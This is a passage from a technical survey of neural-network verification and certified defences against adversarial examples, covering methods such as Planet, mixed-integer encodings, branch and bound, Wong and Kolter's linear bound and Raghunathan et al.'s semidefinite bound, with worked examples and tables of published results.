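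A short rule excludes more combinations than a long one, so Planet, like Reluplex, searches for a small part of the combination that is enough to cause the conflict. It allows the equations for the fixed states to be violated, finds the solution with the smallest total violation, and then requires the most violated equation to hold exactly. It repeats this until no solution remains. The equations required to hold exactly are then enough to form a rule.

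Planet also avoids some calls to the linear programming solver by inferring some node states from the bounds. In one of the paper's examples, two ReLUs feed a max-pooling node, and the output of the second is always at least 0.1. If the SAT solver makes the first ReLU inactive, its output is 0, so the max-pooling node must output the second ReLU's value.

Ehlers first tested Planet on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. It has six inputs, a max-pooling layer and 21 ReLUs. He created 500 problems by searching for the largest radius at which the prediction stayed the same around each of 100 inputs. Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices were too slow to be practical without Planet's linear constraints. Both improved greatly when he added them, and Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet in most cases. So the relaxation contributed more than the specialised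 search, and Gurobi's poor results against Reluplex a few months earlier seem to have resulted from how the problem was encoded.

The other test network classified MNIST digits with 95.05% accuracy. It was a reduced version of LeNet with 48 max-pooling nodes, each with 16 inputs, and 18 ReLUs. Together, these nodes have 2²¹⁰ possible combinations of states (the paper gives 2¹⁶², apparently a slip). For one image of a 3, Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that no change of up to 8% per pixel, excluding the edges of the image, would make the network classify it as a 4. This is weaker than proving local robustness because it rules out only one wrong label. With changes of up to 12%, Planet timed out after four hours.

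Some queries covered every possible image. Planet proved in under five minutes that no image makes the score for "2" at least 50 higher than every other score. It found images with leads of 20 and 30, but timed out on a lead of 35. Problems near the boundary between true and false were the hardest, and Ehlers called the method "quite fragile". Planet could not handle the full LeNet, because solving one linear program to bound one node took more than 30 minutes.

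### One binary variable per ReLU

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. To write a ReLU in this form, one adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

p ≥ 0, p ≥ s, p ≤ b·d, p ≤ s − a(1 − d).

If d = 1, the second and fourth constraints give p = s, so the ReLU is active. If d = 0, the first and third give p = 0. A ReLU whose bounds already determine its state needs no such variable.

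Solvers such as Gurobi first let d take any value between 0 and 1. The largest possible p then occurs where its two upper limits are equal, at d = (s − a)/(b − a), and substituting this into p ≤ b·d gives p ≤ b(s − a)/(b − a). Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) show in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that this is the triangle relaxation. A mixed-integer solver therefore starts from the same relaxation as Planet if it is given the same a and b.

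Replacing −a and b with a large constant M weakens the relaxation, as it did in the encoding that Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi. In the example network, p can then be as large as (x + M)/2 and q as large as (M − x)/2, so the bound on y is M, which is exact only when M = 1.

In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) used interval bounds to choose a separate M for each node, and dropped the binary variable wherever the bounds showed that the node was always active or always inactive. Together with other improvements to the encoding, this made the solver about a hundred times faster than with a plain encoding. Running it on several processor cores increased its speed almost in proportion to the number of cores, up to a limit.

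They also went beyond local robustness by looking for a single amount of change that the network tolerates around every input it assigns to a class with sufficient confidence. They measured this amount by summing the changes to the individual input values, and in their experiments the original class had to remain among the two most probable. Because the result covers all such inputs, it doesn't depend on the choice of test images. But it also covers meaningless images, so a low result may come from an input that would never occur in practice.

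In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (June 2017), Lomuscio and Maganti used a similar encoding to check whether a network can produce a given set of outputs. They reported handling more than 500 ReLUs "with ease", while Katz and colleagues had shown results for 300. They attributed part of the advantage to using one binary variable per ReLU where Katz and colleagues had given Gurobi two. But those two variables had to add up to 1, so the first determined the second. They also used different networks from Katz and colleagues, and acknowledged that an in-depth comparison would have to wait until Katz and colleagues released their data.

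One of their networks balanced a pole on a cart. It had three hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and two outputs, one scoring a push to the left and the other a push to the right. They proved that when the pole leans 4 to 5 degrees to the right, and the cart is near the centre and almost still, the push to the right always scores at least 100 more than the push to the left. This proof covers a single decision and does not show that the pole stays up, whereas the Freiburg group had followed a similar system over time.

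Lomuscio and Maganti also took some precautions against rounding errors by allowing each layer's equations to be off by a small amount, totaling at most 10⁻⁶ in most problems. They treated a solution within that tolerance as a violation, which makes the verifier more likely to report a false violation but less likely to miss a real one.

### Why the bounds matter more than the solver

The strongest results with this encoding came from Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) at MIT, who first described their verifier in November 2017 in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. The results below come from the revised paper of February 2019, so they reflect more than a year of further work.

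Their verifier puts most of its effort into computing the bounds a and b. It calculates interval bounds first and solves linear programs for tighter ones only where a ReLU is still undecided. It computes all bounds for the neighbourhood of the image in question rather than for every possible image. It also uses a and b separately, while the earlier encodings replaced both with one constant M, equal to the larger of −a and b. For example, if s lies between −0.1 and 5, the triangle limits p to about 0.1 at s = 0, but with M = 5 the limit is 2.5.

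Tjeng and colleagues removed these features one at a time and measured the average time per image for an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. They used ε = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They also replaced Gurobi with two free solvers, Cbc and GLPK.

| Version | Average time per image, in seconds |
|---|---|
| Full method with Gurobi | 3.5 |
| Linear programs for all bounds, without interval bounds first | 7.8 |
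| Cbc instead of Gurobi | 18.9 |
| GLPK instead of Gurobi | 35.8 |
| Bounds computed for all possible images | 58.0 |
| One constant M instead of a and b | 4,598 |

Switching to the weakest solver made the verifier ten times slower, and using a single constant made it 1,300 times slower. Most of the extra time in the last row went into calculating bounds, since loose constraints in one layer lead to loose bounds in the next. The figure for GLPK somewhat understates the slowdown, because GLPK reached the 20-minute limit on almost 4% of the images. The gap is still wide enough to support the conclusion that a good encoding of the network matters more than a good solver.

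They then ran the verifier on networks that other groups had designed or trained to be robust. For each test image, it looked for an adversarial example within ε or a proof that none exists. The last column of the next table gives the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which such an example exists. A range means that the verifier ran out of time on some images. The upper end of the range is the certified error, the share of images that are misclassified or not proved locally robust. Networks marked "attacks" were trained on adversarial examples, and the others were trained to keep a provable bound on the error low.

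| Images | Training | ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs, average | ε | Seconds per image | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | linear bound | 48,064 | 312 | 0.1 | 46 | 2.73–2.74% |
| MNIST | linear bound | 4,804 | 121 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 4.38% |
| MNIST | attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 0.1 | 136 | 4.21–7.21% |
| MNIST | attacks | 400 | 55 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 9.74% |
| MNIST | semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 0.1 | 312 | 14.36–30.81% |
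| CIFAR-10 | linear bound | 6,244 | 371 | 2/255 | 22 | 49.84–50.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | linear bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 8/255 | 15 | 77.29–77.60% |

The total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of difficulty. The largest network took 15 seconds per image, while one with 500 ReLUs took more than five minutes. The two MNIST networks with 4,804 ReLUs have identical architectures, but one took 39 times as long as the other. Solving time depended much more on how many ReLUs the bounds left undecided and how many wrong labels the verifier could rule out using the bounds alone. For the faster of the two 4,804-ReLU networks, more than 95% of the images needed no case split.

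The network in the last row has 107,496 ReLUs, but its training left fewer than 2% of them undecided, so the result does not show that complete verification had become practical for large networks in general. The network also misclassified 72.93% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images. The MNIST results are more useful because several of those networks were accurate.

Tjeng and colleagues tested eleven combinations of network and ε, including the seven in the table. In five of the eleven they resolved every image, so the true error rate is known and can be compared with the rate found by a strong attack. The attack was projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that increase the network's error. At ε = 0.1 it found an error rate of 4.11%, and the true rate was 4.38%. For a network trained for ε = 0.4, it found 39.22%, and the true rate was 48.98%, almost ten percentage points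 higher.

On two small MNIST networks, the verifier found the nearest adversarial example 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. But Gurobi also rounds its calculations, so rounding errors could invalidate its proofs, as with Reluplex.

Tjeng and colleagues also found that setting a network's smallest weights to zero can make it easier to verify. When they did this to 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's in the 500-ReLU network, test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the certified error from 30.81% to 18.26%.

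### Binarized networks

A binarized network goes much further in this direction, since its weights and its nodes' outputs can only be −1 or 1. Each node can therefore be written as a logical formula. For example, a node with three inputs and the weights 1, 1 and −1 might output 1 if the weighted sum is positive. This happens exactly when at least two inputs have the same sign as their weights, a condition that can be written with "and", "or" and "not". Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, translated whole networks into such formulas, which an ordinary SAT solver can check without linear programs, relaxations or rounding errors. They reported that the method could check robustness for medium-sized image classifiers. However, binarized networks are difficult to train and usually less accurate. Lazarus and Kochenderfer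 (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, later verified such networks for MNIST and aircraft collision avoidance, and concluded that faster verification might justify these drawbacks.

### Verification as branch and bound

By November 2017 there were several complete verifiers, each tested on its own problems. Bunel and colleagues ran them all on the same problems and argued that they were all forms of branch and bound, a standard method in optimisation.

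First they restate the specification as a margin that must not fall below zero. For "y ≤ 1.2" the margin is 1.2 − y. The search then handles one region of possibilities at a time:

1. Use a relaxation to calculate a lower bound on the margin in the region. If it is above zero, the region contains no counterexample and can be discarded.
2. Run the network on some inputs from the region. If the margin is negative for any of them, the search has found a counterexample and stops.
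3. Otherwise, split the region into smaller ones and repeat.

Reluplex and Planet both split regions by fixing the state of a ReLU, but they calculate bounds differently. Reluplex uses only p ≤ b in place of the triangle's sloping side. For the example network this gives y ≤ 2, so the margin could be −0.8 and the search has to split. Planet's triangles give a margin of at least 0.2, so the search ends immediately. However, Reluplex may find a counterexample through repairs before every state is fixed, while Planet must fix every state before it can report one.

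This description also showed where the tools could improve. Planet drew its triangles once at the start, although each split narrows the possible values. Bunel and colleagues recalculated all bounds and redrew the triangles after every split. They also split the range of one input at a time instead of fixing ReLUs, and chose the input by quickly estimating which split would help most. They based the estimate on the dual of the triangle relaxation, which gives a valid but looser bound without solving the linear program.

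They compared the methods on 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, using one processor core. Reluplex solved 79.26% within two hours. Their best method solved 98.40% within one hour and needed about a hundredth of the time to match Reluplex's result. Planet found no counterexamples. Their best method spent 1.81 seconds on each region, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, but it had far fewer regions to examine. Most of the gain came from the redrawn triangles and the choice of which input to split. Splitting inputs instead of ReLUs made little difference by itself.

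This kind of splitting suits ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, but halving the range of one pixel in an image with hundreds would usually achieve little. Bunel and colleagues also built a set of 27 problems from small MNIST networks, varying the number of inputs, layers and nodes as well as the margin. No method solved more than half of them, and every method slowed down as networks became wider and the margin approached zero. Because the trends were similar for every solver, the group suggested that some properties are inherently hard to verify. They said existing methods were far from able to handle realistic networks.

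The comparison also showed that several mixed-integer versions returned false counterexamples on the vehicle-collision problems, because large constants in the encoding allowed tiny constraint violations.

### Measuring an attack and a defence exactly

Even a verifier that handles only tiny networks can help settle questions about attacks and defences. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (September 2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to find the nearest adversarial example to an image. They started with one that an attack had found and used Reluplex to check whether any existed within half its distance from the image. Each result narrowed the range, and they continued until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001.

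Their network had three hidden layers of 24 nodes and classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. They took ten images and tried to turn each one into the nine other digits, which gave 90 problems. With distance measured as the largest change to any pixel, Reluplex finished 38 of them. In these cases, the examples found by the attack, which Carlini had published with David Wagner, had an average distance of 0.042, while the true minimum averaged 0.038. The attack was close to optimal on average, though in some cases the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the one it found.

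Carlini and colleagues then retrained the network with a defence by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, which adds adversarial examples from a strong attack during training. Bastani and colleagues had warned in 2016 that a network retrained in this way might adapt only to the attack used. Exact minimum distances address this concern, because no future attack can find a closer adversarial example. On the 35 problems that Reluplex finished for both networks, the average minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distance fell in seven of the 35, by an average of about 13%.

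Carlini and colleagues presented this as the first proof that a defence not designed for provable robustness had increased it. The result applies to one very small network and to the 35 problems that Reluplex could finish, which may not be typical of all 90. They argued that a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably fail on a small one, so tests on a small dataset can expose bad defences. Success on a small network is weaker evidence that a defence works on a large one.

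The retrained network was also much easier to verify. Reluplex finished 81 of its 90 problems, compared with 38 for the original. Carlini and colleagues suspected that this was because fewer ReLUs changed state between an image and its adversarial example, but they found no significant difference between the two networks. That count compares only two points, while a solver has to consider every ReLU that could change state anywhere in the neighbourhood. Tjeng and colleagues later found that in networks trained for robustness, whatever the training method, the bounds determine the state of a large share of the ReLUs, which may explain why the retrained network was easier to verify.

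## May 2017 to January 2018: bounds that certify robustness, and training for them

Complete verifiers could measure a defence exactly, but only on small networks, and they often took minutes or hours per image. Meanwhile, attackers kept breaking the defences that researchers proposed for larger networks. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) lists several cases. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, worked until Carlini and Wagner designed a stronger attack. In 2017 one group wrote that adversarial examples were no cause for worry once an object's angle and distance varied, and another group soon built examples that survived such changes. Attackers broke many of the defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, before the review period ended. Wong and Kolter considered the attackers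 the winners, since fooling a classifier even once can have serious consequences.

A proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but the complete verifiers were too slow to use in training. Tjeng and colleagues later needed an average of 3.5 seconds per image for an MNIST network that was unusually easy to verify. At that speed, checking the 60,000 training images once in each of 100 rounds of training would take about eight months. Several groups therefore gave up completeness and looked for a sound bound that took about as much computation as running the network. They then trained the network to make the bound tight.

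Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, explain why such a bound is also a safer training target than an attack. An attack may miss the worst input near the image, so the loss it finds can be too low. Training to minimise this loss can then favour weights on which the attack performs badly, the problem Bastani and colleagues had pointed out. A sound bound can err only by being too high, which makes the network look worse than it is, so training tends to avoid weights where the bound is loose.

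### Dividing the margin by the slope

In May 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko derived a bound that needs no solver in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. A classifier gives an input x the label c when f_c(x) is the highest score. Before the label can change to j, the difference f_c − f_j has to fall to zero. If this difference falls by at most L per unit of distance, the input has to move at least (f_c(x) − f_j(x))/L.

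The constant L only has to hold near x, which leads to the full statement. Choose a radius R, let L_j be the steepest slope of f_c − f_j anywhere within R of x, and the label cannot change within the distance

min( R, the smallest value of (f_c(x) − f_j(x))/L_j over all other labels j ).

The minimum includes the radius R because nothing is known about the slope beyond that distance. Any R gives a valid guarantee, so one can search for the R that gives the largest guarantee.

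The theorem requires scores without kinks, so this example uses a smooth classifier with one input, in which the score for "small" exceeds the score for "large" by 0.25 − x². It assigns the same labels as the example network y = |x|, since the difference reaches zero at 0.5 and −0.5. At x₀ = 0.1, the difference is 0.24. Its slope at x has size 2|x|, which is at most 0.8 within R = 0.3 of x₀. Dividing the difference by this maximum slope gives 0.24/0.8 = 0.3. No other R gives a larger guarantee, because a smaller R caps the guarantee at R and a larger R includes steeper slopes. The guaranteed distance is therefore 0.3, while the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.4.

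The slope has to come from a neighbourhood, as two simpler calculations show. If the inputs run from −1 to 1, the steepest slope anywhere is 2, which guarantees a distance of only 0.12. The slope at x₀ itself is 0.2, which would suggest a distance of 1.2, three times too far. The fast gradient sign method also uses the slope at a single point, because it treats the network as linear around the image. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, several defences had made networks flat very close to the training images but sharply curved just beyond. Attacks based on the slope at the image then failed, while stronger attacks still found adversarial examples.

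For a linear classifier, the bound is exact. If the difference between two scores is 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the input is (1, 1), the difference is 7 and the slope is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the decision boundary is 7/5 = 1.4 away in Euclidean distance. If distance means the largest change to any coordinate, the slope is 3 + 4 = 7 and the distance is 1.

Hein and Andriushchenko worked out the bound for Euclidean distance and two types of classifier: kernel methods, which score an input by its similarity to the training examples, and neural networks with one hidden layer. In the networks, they replaced the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation whose slope rises steadily from 0 to 1. Within R of the image, each hidden node's input can change by only a limited amount, which limits the slope of its softplus. Combining these limits over all pairs of hidden nodes gives a bound on L_j. In a deeper network,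 one would have to follow almost every path through the layers separately, and the amount of computation grows rapidly.

The local calculation gave larger guarantees than a single global slope did. On networks with 1,024 hidden nodes, the global guarantees were on average 13% to 69% as large as the local ones, depending on the data and the training method.

The formula also suggests how to train a more robust network. Ordinary training already increases the margin in the numerator. To reduce the denominator, Hein and Andriushchenko added a penalty equal to the average of ‖∇f_l(xᵢ) − ∇f_m(xᵢ)‖² over all training inputs xᵢ and all pairs of labels l and m, which they called cross-Lipschitz regularisation. It penalises differences between gradients because two scores that change by the same amount keep their order. But the penalty measures these differences only at the training inputs, while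 the denominator depends on the largest difference in a neighbourhood, so minimising the penalty doesn't directly minimise the denominator.

On MNIST the penalty improved the guarantees with similar or better test accuracy. For one image of a 1, the smallest change that Hein and Andriushchenko's attack found had a Euclidean length of 1.2 with weight decay and 1.1 with dropout, two standard ways to regularise a network. With the new penalty it was 2.6, and the changed image really did lie between a 1 and an 8. On CIFAR-10 the guarantees did not improve significantly, and on German traffic signs dropout gave clearly better accuracy than the penalty, with guarantees almost as good. They also trained a 32-layer network with the penalty. Attacks then needed changes two to three times as large, but they had no guarantee for this network and called tight bounds for deep networks a major open problem.

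They describe their guarantees for individual inputs as the first of their kind, but that claim is too broad, because Katz and colleagues had already proved local robustness at individual inputs of an ACAS Xu network in February 2017. Their guarantee was new in that it came from a formula that a training procedure could use.

### Bounds that multiply through the layers

Peck, Roels and colleagues (2017), in *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations*, covered deep convolutional networks. They derived a bound for each common type of layer and passed the estimate back from the output to the input, one layer at a time. The resulting guarantee was very small. A conference reviewer objected that the adversarial examples found by the fast gradient method were several orders of magnitude farther away than the bounds, but noted that the weakness of the attack might explain part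 of the gap, since a better attack would find closer examples.

Later measurements suggest that most of the looseness comes from computing bounds layer by layer. Wong and Kolter took a network with random weights, two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 nodes and two outputs, and let each input change by up to 0.05. The first output actually varied between 1.81 and 1.85, but simple layer-by-layer ranges, like the interval bounds for the example network, placed it between −11.68 and 13.47. The error grows with every layer. The triangle relaxation gave a range close to the true one for the same network.

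### Wong and Kolter: the linear program as a backward pass

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University released their method in November 2017. They replaced every undecided ReLU with its triangle relaxation, then minimized the correct label's score minus each wrong label's score. This takes one linear program for each image and wrong label, and the image is certified if every minimum is positive. Planet used the same relaxation as one step in a complete search, whereas Wong and Kolter used it without case splits.

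Solving thousands of large linear programs in every round of training was still too slow. They avoided this by using the dual of the linear program. In the earlier example network, summing two triangle constraints gave the bound y ≤ 1. Any suitably weighted sum of the constraints gives a valid bound, and the dual is the problem of finding the weights that give the best one. The best weights give the same bound as the linear program. But since all permitted weights give a valid bound, one can also choose them by a fixed rule and skip the optimisation.

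Their rule amounts to a single backward pass through the network, much like backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights. The pass starts with a coefficient of 1 on the quantity to be bounded and multiplies by each layer's weights in turn. It leaves the coefficient unchanged at an active ReLU, sets it to 0 at an inactive one, and multiplies it by b/(b − a) at an undecided one, where a and b are again the lower and upper limits of the ReLU's input. This factor is the slope of the triangle's upper side.

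With x₀ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the example network's input x lies between −0.2 and 0.4. The label is "small", and the certificate requires y to stay below 0.5.

1. The output is p + q, so both hidden nodes start with a coefficient of 1.
2. The first node's input runs from −0.2 to 0.4, so its coefficient becomes 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The second node's input runs from −0.4 to 0.2, which gives 1/3.
3. The weights from the input are 1 and −1, so the coefficient that arrives at x is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.
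4. The upper sides of the triangles do not pass through zero, and each adds −ab/(b − a) = 0.08/0.6, or about 0.133.

The bound is the sum of the value at x₀, ε times the size of the coefficient, and these additions, which gives 0.033 + 0.1 + 0.267 = 0.4. This is below 0.5, so the input is certified, and 0.4 happens to be the exact maximum. Interval bounds would give 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is too high to certify the input.

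Where a coefficient is negative, the bound needs a lower limit on the ReLU's output. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 works. Wong and Kolter used the slope b/(b − a) here too, which keeps the whole pass linear.

The pass needs a and b for every node. They obtained these with the same method, bounding each node in turn, from the first layer onwards. This step takes the most computation, about one pass for each input value and one for each undecided ReLU. An MNIST image has 784 input values, but a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph has 150,528, and they called the calculation "completely infeasible" for ImageNet.

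Finally, they replaced the actual differences between scores in the usual loss function with the worst-case differences. They proved that the resulting loss is never below the true worst-case loss. Every step is differentiable, so ordinary gradient methods can minimise this loss.

### What the certified networks achieved

For images, Wong and Kolter used a network with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 nodes, which they tested on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For recognising human activities from sensor data, they used a network with a single hidden layer of 500 nodes. The attack in the table is projected gradient descent.

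| Data | ε | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, certified training | Error under attack, certified training | Certified error, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

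For the ordinarily trained networks, the same bound certified no images in the three image sets. Those networks were not robust anyway, since the attack raised their error to between 64% and 83%. Certified training was therefore well worthwhile on MNIST, where it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it more than doubled the test error on Fashion-MNIST.

Tjeng and colleagues almost certainly verified the same MNIST network later, since theirs also had 4,804 ReLUs and the same error under attack. They found a true error of 4.38%, so the quickly computed bound had overestimated it by 1.44 percentage points.

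Training made the bound this tight partly by leaving few ReLUs that could be either active or inactive depending on the attack, which also made the network easy for Tjeng and colleagues to verify. In the last hidden layer, about 90% of the ReLUs stayed inactive no matter how the attacker perturbed the input.

A network can have a tight bound on its error under attack and still be too inaccurate to be useful. Wong and Kolter also trained networks on the human activity data with increasing values of ε. At ε = 0.25, the certified error was 64.47%, barely above the 64.24% error under a simple attack, but the test error without any attack had risen to 47.66%. At ε = 1, all three figures were 81.80%, as they would be for a network that is perfectly robust because it gives every input the same label.

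The MNIST network took about five hours to train on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. Some runs at ε = 0.1 failed unless ε started at 0.05 and increased gradually. Wong and Kolter thought the approach was more likely to work on large networks than complete verifiers were, because the computation it required did not grow exponentially. They described their network as "by far the largest" verified network they knew of.

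The certificate can also be used on new images, whose correct labels are unknown. The system calculates the bound for the label the network predicts and flags the image if it can't certify that label. This test flags every adversarial example made by altering a correctly classified image by at most ε, though it also flags some harmless images.

### A semidefinite bound for one hidden layer

Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang worked on the same problem at Stanford. Steinhardt was also active in the AI risk community. Their paper dates from January 2018, but they had an initial version before Wong and Kolter's appeared, and both groups describe the work as independent. Raghunathan and her colleagues considered only networks with one hidden layer.

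Like Hein and Andriushchenko, they began with the steepest slope near the image. Because they measured distance by the largest change to any pixel, the slope is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives with respect to each pixel. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU adds a fixed amount to each derivative when it is active and nothing when it is inactive. To find the steepest slope, they therefore had to find the combination of active and inactive ReLUs that makes the sum largest.

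To simplify this, they allowed any combination of active nodes, including combinations that no input produces. This can weaken the guarantee. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every input, so its slope is 1. Allowing both nodes to be active at once gives a slope of 2, because each contributes 1, and the guaranteed distance is then half the true one.

Even with this simplification, the problem remains hard. Let sᵣ, between 0 and 1, record how active hidden node r is, and let tᵢ, between −1 and 1, stand for the direction in which the attacker moves pixel i. With wᵣᵢ for the weight from pixel i to node r, and vᵣ for the node's weight in the difference between two scores, the steepest slope is at most

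the maximum of Σ tᵢ wᵣᵢ vᵣ sᵣ over all permitted s and t.

Each term contains a product of two unknowns, so this is not a linear program. It resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between them. Goemans and Williamson had found a good approximation for MAXCUT in 1995, and Raghunathan and colleagues adapted it. They rescaled s so that every unknown lies between −1 and 1, and collected all products of two unknowns in a matrix P. Such a matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and no entry on its diagonal exceeds 1. They kept these two conditions but dropped the requirement that P consist of products, which gave them a semidefinite program that standard software can solve. The program is a relaxation of the original problem, so its maximum is a sound bound.

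The maximum depends on the network's weights and not on the image. Ten digits give 45 pairs of labels, and solving for each pair took roughly ten minutes, so one network took about eight hours. After that, certifying an image only requires comparing each margin with ε times a known number. The linear bound has to be recomputed for every image, but it can take into account that many ReLUs cannot change state near a particular image, which the semidefinite bound does not.

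For training, Raghunathan and colleagues also used the dual, which replaces the semidefinite program with a search over some extra variables. Each choice of these variables gives a valid bound, and computing it mainly requires finding the largest eigenvalue of one matrix. They adjusted the extra variables together with the network's weights, so the bound tightened during training. The final certificate was almost as good as the one from solving the program exactly.

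A network with 500 hidden nodes, trained on MNIST, had a test error of 4.2% and a certificate that no attack with ε = 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. Its error under attack was 16%, compared with 11% for a network of the same design trained on adversarial examples. But the certified bound for the adversarially trained network was far above 11%, so a stronger attack on it could not be ruled out.

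### Comparing the MNIST certificates

At ε = 0.1, the main figures are 5.82% for the linear bound and 35% for the semidefinite one, but they come from networks of different depths. Wong and Kolter therefore trained a network of the smaller design with their own method and gave it to the other group, who applied both bounds to both networks.

| Network | Trained on | Error under attack | Semidefinite bound | Linear bound |
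|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 500 nodes | semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| One hidden layer, 500 nodes | linear bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |
| Convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | linear bound | 4.11% | not applicable | 5.82% |

When both methods use the same network architecture, the linear bound guarantees an error rate of at most 26%, compared with 35% for the semidefinite bound. However, the network trained with the linear bound makes more errors under attack and, according to Wong and Kolter, on unaltered images too. Most of the advantage of the 5.82% result therefore comes from the deeper convolutional network, which the semidefinite method could not yet handle.

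At 99% and 93%, each bound is nearly worthless on the network trained for the other, although both networks resist attacks fairly well. Training makes a network robust, but it also fits the network to one particular method of proof. A company with an already trained network could not expect either method to certify that network, however robust it was. Raghunathan and colleagues compare this with software, where verifying an arbitrary program is hopeless in general but programmers can write programs so that they can be verified.

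Tjeng and colleagues brought the certified error of a semidefinite-trained network down to 30.81%. If this was the network behind the 35% figure, at least four percentage points of that figure came from the looseness of the bound.

The published figures vary slightly, but none of the differences changes the comparison. Raghunathan and colleagues cite the 2017 version of the rival paper and give its MNIST result as 5.7%. The June 2018 version gives 5.82% in its results but "less than 5.8%" in its abstract, which is inconsistent. It also reports a certified error for SVHN of 40.67% in one place and 42.09% in another, probably from different runs. The semidefinite network's error under attack is 15% in one place and 16% elsewhere. The 35% figure is the same in both papers.

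### A guarantee about the average

In October 2017, Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues published *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, which certifies a bound on the average loss an attacker could cause when the average size of the changes, taken over the whole population of inputs, is limited. The other bounds cover one input at a time, with a fixed limit ε on each change.

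If the cost is the squared distance, moving every input by 0.1 has an average cost of 0.01, and so does moving one input in a hundred by 1 and leaving the rest alone. The certificate covers both attacks, so it allows changes far larger than 0.1. But it doesn't guarantee a low loss on any particular input, because the loss on a few inputs can be very high while the average stays low. This budget is called a Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one probability distribution into another.

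During training, their method searches for the input z that maximises the loss at z minus γ times the cost of moving there from the real example. If the loss curves gently enough and γ is large enough, the penalty outweighs the curvature and this expression has a single peak. Gradient ascent then finds the true worst case, which it may not do when an attack searches a fixed neighbourhood. The argument fails for networks with ReLUs, because their kinks break the smoothness condition. Building on the hardness proof by Katz and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst case is NP-hard for such networks, and they recommend smooth activation functions instead. A large γ also means a small budget, so they describe the guarantees as suited to small or moderate amounts of robustness.

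Training took only 5 to 10 times as long as usual, far less time than Wong and Kolter's method took. Under suitable assumptions, the certificate also covers the population the training data came from. Wong and Kolter acknowledged that their own work lacked this advantage, but they saw no clear way to translate the guarantee into one with a fixed limit on each change. Because the certificate is about an average, it doesn't establish whether an attacker can make a particular stop sign look like a speed limit sign.

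### Is a small pixel-wise ball the right specification?

All the certified errors for images concern changes of at most ε to each pixel. A real-world attacker has no reason to respect that limit. Wong and Kolter raise this objection themselves, noting that other researchers had fooled face recognition with specially made glasses and image classifiers with simple rotations and shifts. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, a change of 1 on the usual 0-to-1 scale and ten times the ε of the MNIST certificates. The certified network may well classify the shifted digit correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

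The problem is also easier on MNIST than on other datasets, because most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and rounding each one to black or white removes most changes of 0.1. Wong and Kolter remark that this rounding is a reasonable defence for MNIST. On SVHN they certified an ε of only 0.01, about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, and about two images in five still failed.

Raghunathan and colleagues defend the pixel-wise limit as a first step. Researchers use it as a proxy because it is hard to define formally which changes people cannot notice, and nobody yet knew how to build an accurate image classifier that was robust even in this sense. This is a fair reason to study the limit, since people would overlook changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and a method that cannot handle those cannot handle every change a person would overlook. But a method that does handle them may still fail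 on other changes people would overlook. Wong and Kolter concede this, writing that much work remains to understand which changes classifiers should withstand. They expected the resulting sets of inputs to have complicated shapes, which would be harder to bound than a box around an image.

There may also be a limit to the robustness that any training method can achieve. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth function generates the images from d independent random numbers, and that changing these numbers changes the image by at most L times as much. Then, for any classifier that assigns at most half of the images to each class, more than 80% of images lie within a distance of 2L of an image with a different label. If d = 1,000 and L = 1, and the images are scaled to match, an image has a typical size of about 32, and a change of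 size 2 would be enough to change the label of most images. No method can certify these images at a radius larger than 2L, because they have adversarial examples within that distance.

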